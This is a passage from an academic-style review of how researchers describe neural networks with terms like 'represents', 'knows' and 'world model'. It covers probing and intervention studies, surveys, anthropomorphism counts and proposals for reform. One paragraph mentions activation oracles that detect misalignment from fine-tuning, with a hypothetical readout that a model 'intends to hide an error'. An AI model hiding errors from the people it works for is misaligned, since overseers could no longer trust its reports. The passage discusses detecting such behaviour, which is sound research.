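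The researchers found such "parasite features" in real models. Llama 3.1 8B answers 91 for 27 + 64, which involves carrying a 1. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found an apparent "carry" variable. When they replaced its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer changed to 81, as it would if the school algorithm skipped the carry. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the removal, so this test alone is not conclusive. The researchers could also make the same signal shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. Together, the two results make it very unlikely that the model uses this variable to add.

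Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can find parasite features, under stricter conditions. Restricting the search to one class of maps is therefore not enough to make a claim convincing without other tests, such as removing the supposed variable or repeating the search on a random network.

Geiger and colleagues would add a requirement that explanations generalise. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because the map lets a researcher control the network, but they deny that every such claim explains much. An explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should also manage it with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. An artificial map fitted to the old examples gives no reason to expect that it will predict new ones. The restriction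 on maps then depends on what the explanation is for, which makes "implements" less absolute than it sounded in symbolic AI, but it gives critics a way to prove a claim wrong.

### Structure that researchers found

The task with two pairs also provides some of the best evidence that networks can learn symbol-like structure. Some psychologists had thought that the task required a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise, but a network trained by ordinary back-propagation did generalise. When researchers looked for the algorithm inside it, no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating a layer's activations revealed B₁ and B₂. Nobody had designed these variables, and the search could have failed, as it did when researchers used rotations to look for a carry variable in Llama.

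Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments limit the result somewhat, since the linear match in their version of the network was much worse in the third layer than in the first. A parasite feature is also possible in principle. Successful prediction is harder to dismiss. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would correctly answer altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

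Fodor and Pylyshyn could call the network with B₁ and B₂ a symbolic machine built from unusual parts. Smolensky could answer that the network's variables are spread over many neurons and that it follows the algorithm only approximately. The experiment fits both descriptions, but it rules out the assumption that a programmer must supply this kind of structure.

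## Four explanations for why the words persist

Researchers describe neural networks with words from symbolic AI, even though tests of whether those words fit have given mixed results. The words may persist because they are true of neural networks, or because they help people predict what a network will do, whether or not they are literally true. They may also persist because AI borrowed them from neighbouring fields along with their associations, or because universities, companies and newspapers reward people who use them. Several of these explanations may be right at once, and the importance of each may differ from word to word.

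### If the words are true

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal representations. They collect conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them, without defending a theory of their own.

| Condition | Requirement | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
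| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes that read the board from Othello-GPT |
| Causal power | These states affect the output | Edits to Othello-GPT's board that change its moves |
| Ordinary reasoning | The states affect behaviour in ways that resemble everyday reasoning | Networks that track the hidden process behind their data |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among things | GPT-3's grasp of directions and colours |
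| Selection | Something like evolution gave the states their function | Training that keeps whatever reduces prediction error |

The evidence about hidden processes comes from Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These models are simple processes that move between states an observer can't see and emit a symbol at each step. The networks' activations had the same geometry as the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, even when that geometry was a fractal.

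To test directions, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of 0s with a single 1, along with a few examples that named the 1's position. After examples of north and east only, the model could also identify south and west. It still learned from the examples when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual meanings. The experiment tested only the model's answers, so it is indirect evidence about the structure of the model's internal states.

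Goldstein and Levinstein concede that some results count against their claim, such as the impossible map of Manhattan and the failures on reversed questions. They suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but "extremely complex and context-sensitive". This makes their claim hard to refute, because even a failure then counts as evidence of a more complicated representation. They also accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may partly meet some of them. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, so their argument supports the word "represents" much better than "knows".

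Even if the words are accurate, that may not be why people use them. If accuracy were the reason, researchers would presumably use "represents" more readily as the evidence for a representation grew.

### A survey of brain researchers

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) tested something close to this for research on brains. The study analysed survey answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of 736 people who completed the survey. Participants read about experiments in which a neuron or brain area became active when someone saw a face. They then rated six descriptions of this activity on a seven-point scale: that it represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

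The overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged a particular piece of brain activity, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented a face. They were more willing to say that it responded to the face, processed it or carried information about it. The answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

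Favela and Machery also told some participants that the brain area responded only to faces, and others that it responded to houses too. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces, but the difference was not statistically significant among neuroscientists. Telling participants that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on their use of the word. When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house.

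These answers are hard to explain if researchers reserve "represents" for states that a system uses and that can be wrong. But the test of use was rather weak. Participants learned that the area was connected to a larger network, but they were not told that anyone had changed what a person recognised by altering the area's activity. The survey also concerned brains, and its recruitment excluded computer scientists.

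Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise for researchers' purposes, and that researchers might reform or eliminate it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, objects that this treats sorting things into representations and non-representations as the concept's only use. Engineers sometimes model traffic as a fluid. They would hesitate if a survey asked whether the cars on a certain road were a fluid, but we couldn't tell from this whether fluid mechanics helps them predict traffic jams. An earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017), started from the similar observation that neuroscientists have no agreed definition of representation, and that this hasn't held up their research.

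### If the words are useful

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, develop this defence for mental terms in general. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we explain people's behaviour by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Someone who sees a person running towards a bus stop and assumes that they want to catch the bus can predict that they will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about their neurons. According to van Dijk and colleagues, such predictions are all the justification these terms need. Nobody can observe "real" understanding from outside, in a person or in a machine.

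The same applies to someone using a chatbot. Saying that it has confused two people with the same name explains the error and suggests what to type next. This way of talking is less helpful for some other machines. Engineers who want to land a rover on Mars do better to use physics than to attribute wishes to the rover. Van Dijk and colleagues add that scientists may have good reasons to be stricter than users about such descriptions, because a scientific description should also fit with other accepted theories and cover many cases simply.

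The argument from unobservability is weaker for neural networks than for people, because researchers can record and change any activation in a network. This lets them check whether an internal state does what its name suggests.

If the words persist because they are useful, they should lead to successful predictions, and the record is mixed. The idea that Othello-GPT represents a board led researchers to change one of the discs in that representation, and the network's moves changed as expected. The idea that a language model stores facts like a database implied that edits should work best in the layers where tracing had found the fact, and that a model could look up a fact starting from either of the two things it connects, but both predictions failed. The experiments were still informative. A word that suggests testable hypotheses is useful to researchers even when some of the hypotheses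 are false, though it is less useful to readers who never hear about the tests.

Tools that translate internal activity into text are further evidence that the words are useful. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These "activation oracles" also worked on cases far from their training data. They could uncover misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend) introduced by fine-tuning.

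The vocabulary of such a tool doesn't have to be literally true. If the tool translates some activity as "the model intends to hide an error", the translation is useful when hidden errors usually follow, even if the model has no intentions. But the same words could also lead readers to expect warnings in situations where the tool has never worked. The probes for true and false statements failed in this way when researchers added "not" to the sentences. To judge when a translation is reliable, users need to know what the underlying state responds to and what it affects.

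### Words borrowed in both directions

*Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) traces the vocabulary to borrowing. A new science lacks words for some of what it studies, so it takes them from neighbouring fields. Floridi and Nobre compare this to the political theorist Carl Schmitt's claim that modern ideas of the state are secular versions of theological ones, with the omnipotent God turned into the omnipotent lawgiver. A borrowed term keeps some of its old connections, and people in the new field may scrutinise it less because it is already familiar.

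AI researchers borrowed "neuron", "memory" and "learning" from psychology and neuroscience, while psychologists and neuroscientists borrowed "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from computing and engineering. Floridi and Nobre argue that, as a result, AI researchers now describe computers as if they had psychological properties, and brain scientists describe people as if they were computers. One of their examples is "attention", which in psychology and neuroscience means giving priority to signals that matter for what an animal or person is doing. In a transformer, it means calculating weights that determine how much other tokens contribute to one token's vector. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarities between the two superficial.

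"World model" has a similar history. Craik, a psychologist, explained thought by comparing it to machines such as the tide predictor, and AI researchers later applied the idea to machines again. They also borrowed methods. As Baker and colleagues note, linear decoding is a standard way to study both brain areas and the layers of neural networks. A researcher who moves between neuroscience and AI can therefore use the same experiments and analyses, and describe the results in the same words.

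Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the comparison between brains and computers as the latest in a series of metaphors. Descartes described the nervous system as hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, and 20th-century scientists compared it to telephone wiring. Bender concludes that the current metaphor reflects its time and isn't the only possible one. But this history doesn't show that the computer metaphor is as poor as the earlier ones. Computers can recognise faces and hold conversations, which makes them at least a more promising comparison than pianos.

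If borrowing explains the usage, "representation" should mean much the same in neighbouring fields and be equally vague in all of them. The survey partly supports this. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers gave similar answers, and Favela and Machery found no sign that the concept had developed differently across these fields. But the survey did not include computer scientists, who, according to Baker and colleagues, often use the word more loosely, for any function of the data.

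Borrowing alone also can't explain why some terms survive and others don't. In a 1973 debate, John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", recalled that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group had tried the neutral name "Complex Information Processing". It failed because other researchers could say their information was complex too. McCarthy also said he had invented his own term "when we were trying to get money for a summer study" in 1956.

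Bender treats the name "artificial intelligence" as marketing, as do Floridi and Nobre, but McCarthy's recollection is more complicated. Some years earlier, he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had collected a volume of papers. Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy, so they called it *Automata Studies*, and to McCarthy's disappointment nearly all the papers they received were about automata. He decided not to fly "any false flags anymore". He thought the bolder name was also more honest because it stated the field's long-term goal, though a sincerely chosen name can still help to raise money.

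### Rewards for words with two meanings

LaCroix and colleagues put such rewards at the centre of their explanation. Most words have several related meanings, and this polysemy is usually harmless. The researchers call it strategic when a speaker gains from the audience hearing more than one meaning. They coined "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", for the form they find in AI. It means using a word with a narrow technical definition in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while still being able to fall back on the definition.

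One of their examples is "introspection", which a technical paper may define, roughly, as a model's ability to report facts about itself that a stronger model can't recover from the first model's training data. Another paper uses words like "thought" and "metacognition" and says in a footnote that they imply neither consciousness nor human-like mechanisms. Someone who sees only the title will probably think of a mind examining itself, and researchers can point critics to the footnote. The caveat about "reasoning" in the first chain-of-thought paper worked similarly.

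LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that a term's effects are foreseeable and that institutions reward them. They argue that no one has to intend to deceive, so the explanation can hold even if most researchers are sincere. A striking term makes a paper look novel, sets a company's product apart from its competitors, gives a journalist a story and suggests growth to an investor. Each use also makes the term more familiar to the next person. They compare such terms to political code words, which people can repeat without knowing what the words signal to others. They hold researchers responsible for the misunderstanding because it is predictable, even when the researchers use scare quotes or add a disclaimer.

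This explains how misleading vocabulary can spread without anyone lying. It also makes the explanation harder to test, because innocent and strategic uses of a word can look identical in print. A test would have to measure what readers take each word to mean. LaCroix and colleagues' main examples, such as "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment", have more vivid everyday meanings than "representation". "World model" fits their account better, because the same phrase describes both a record of 64 squares in a research paper and a commercial product that generates whole environments.

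Rewards may explain a word's spread better than they explain its origin. LaCroix and colleagues trace "hallucination" to 1982, when a paper on text processing used it for cases where a program completely misread a text and gave no sign of having done so. Image researchers later used it for details that were false but sometimes helpful. Both uses long predate chatbots and the investment in them.

Being rewarded for using a word isn't evidence that the word is wrong. A true description of an impressive system would also attract attention, so this explanation can be combined with any of the others.

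### Counting human-like sentences

If rewards drive the vocabulary, human-like descriptions should become more common as AI attracts more attention, and they should be strongest in writing for outsiders. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a way to measure this. They take a sentence that mentions, say, a system or an algorithm, hide the mention, and have a small language model predict which pronoun would fit in the gap. The score is

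A = log [P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)].

If "he" and "she" together are twice as likely as "it", the score is log 2, or about 0.7. A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, so "it" and similar pronouns were typically about 27 times as likely as human ones.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 in computational linguistics. Scores rose steadily from 2007 onwards, and papers about language models scored higher than others. News headlines about the papers scored much higher than the abstracts.

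*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extends the counts to the end of 2024 and reports the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above 0.

| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics, 2007–2022 | 5% | 11% |
| Computer science, January 2023 – December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Papers on language models, January 2023 – December 2024 | over 40% | 48% |

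The first row comes from a different collection of papers than the other two, so the rows don't form a single trend. Within computational linguistics, interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were among the topics with the highest shares, while traditional topics such as syntax had the lowest.

If rewards were at work, we would expect both the rise and the gap between headlines and abstracts. But the systems also changed during these years. A paper about a program that holds conversations will contain more sentences in which the program answers or decides something, and authors may choose those verbs because they are accurate or convenient. The newer figures also depend on how many sentences in an abstract mention a system. If each such sentence had a 10% chance of scoring above 0, 27% of abstracts with three such sentences would count as human-like, as would 41% of abstracts with five.

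The score can also be a poor measure of what a sentence claims. In *AnthroScore*, a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" scores high, while one about models that can mimic human cognition scores low. The counts also don't single out "represent", "know" or "world model". A more direct test of the reward explanation would compare the words in a paper's title with those in its results section, and check whether papers with stronger titles receive more coverage than other papers with similar findings.

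### A result without the words

Another way to find out what the words contribute is to do without them. A typical summary of the Othello experiments might be: "Othello-GPT represents the board, knows whose discs are where, and uses this world model to choose its moves." Without "represent", "know" and "model", the probing result becomes:

A linear function of one layer's activations classifies each square with 99.6% accuracy as empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent.

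The intervention needs a second sentence:

When researchers add the function's direction for "mine" to the activations, the network's top-ranked moves change to the legal ones on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position instead of 2.72.

This version is much longer, which matters to people who discuss such results every day. It also leaves out the connection between the two findings. "Represents the board" suggests that one internal record explains both, and that other experiments on this record should succeed too. A writer can restore some of that connection by adding that the activations the function takes as input also determine the moves.

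The notion of a mistake is harder to keep in the restatement. Suppose the function outputs "mine" for a disc that belongs to the opponent, and the network then ranks an illegal move first. Using the restatement, we can say that the output differs from the board and that the move fits the output, but not that the network was wrong about the disc, because that requires a standard for what the activations are supposed to track. Goldstein and Levinstein think training supplies this standard. Anyone who disagrees would find nothing missing from the restatement on this point.

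The restatement also has advantages. It makes clear that researchers chose the labels and the type of function, and it doesn't suggest that the network can try out moves in advance.

Without the three words, the finding about a map of the world in Llama-2 is that a linear function of the activations at the end of a place name predicts the place's coordinates with an R² of 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't change a city's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers changed, so the term "world model" suggests a use for the coordinates that the experiment didn't test. The claim that a model knows when a statement is false becomes the claim that a probe usually separated true statements from false ones but did much worse on negated versions.

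Such words are hard to remove completely. "Language model" contains one of the three, and LaCroix and colleagues consider the whole term misleading because it suggests to non-specialists that the system captures what language means. They mention a proposal to name the architecture in scientific papers instead.

### Proposals for reform

The mildest remedy is to keep "represents" and say what it means each time. The framework of Baker and colleagues helps with this because it separates questions that the word combines. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Writers could therefore report separately whether a state carries information, whether the information matters for the task, whether its format is easy to read, and whether the system uses it. Freire and colleagues similarly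 accept mental terms in general as shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit.

Such a clarification would take a sentence or two per paper and prevent many of the misunderstandings between researchers. It would help people who see only a headline less, and LaCroix and colleagues don't think that clarifications excuse a misleading term. They want researchers to follow McDermott and use "colourless" technical language instead. Freire and colleagues report a similar suggestion from Melanie Mitchell, who would replace "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that its output contains the answer. That is safer, but it no longer distinguishes a system that correctly answers one wording of a question from one that also handles paraphrases and questions about what the answer implies, so researchers would need further terms for that difference.

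Dropping borrowed words altogether could also hinder research. LaCroix and colleagues themselves give the example of reinforcement learning. Psychologists' work on reward influenced learning algorithms, and neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of errors in predicted reward. The shared vocabulary helped ideas move both into and out of AI research.

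Others have coined new terms, but these often have misleading associations too. Freire and colleagues describe several proposed replacements for "hallucination". "Mirage" implies that the user, rather than the machine, experiences the illusion. "Confabulation" is still a psychological term. For programs that imitate a particular person, one group suggested "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", but critics replied that even this implied more psychological accuracy than the programs have. New terms seem to work best when they describe what an experiment measured. For example, "factual association" describes the links that researchers edit in a model's weights.

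Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about the assumptions behind the words than the words themselves, and want researchers to pursue human-like and other approaches side by side. The phrase "chain of thought", for example, makes it natural to assume that a model should work through a problem in language. Hao and colleagues dropped this assumption and fed a model's final internal state back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. On this view, the vocabulary may do the most harm by keeping researchers from thinking of some experiments, and changing the terms alone wouldn't fix that.

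Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform a language by decree, but they expect meanings to improve as knowledge improves. People still say the sun rises, although they know the Earth turns. To sell steam engines, James Watt compared them with horses in mines and defined one horsepower as lifting 550 pounds one foot every second. People still use the unit and understand that it only measures power.

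Watt defined "horsepower" in a way that anyone could check with a weight and a clock. Researchers have no comparable agreement on what to measure before they say that a network represents something. If papers routinely stated which tests an internal state had passed, "representation" could acquire a more definite meaning without being replaced.
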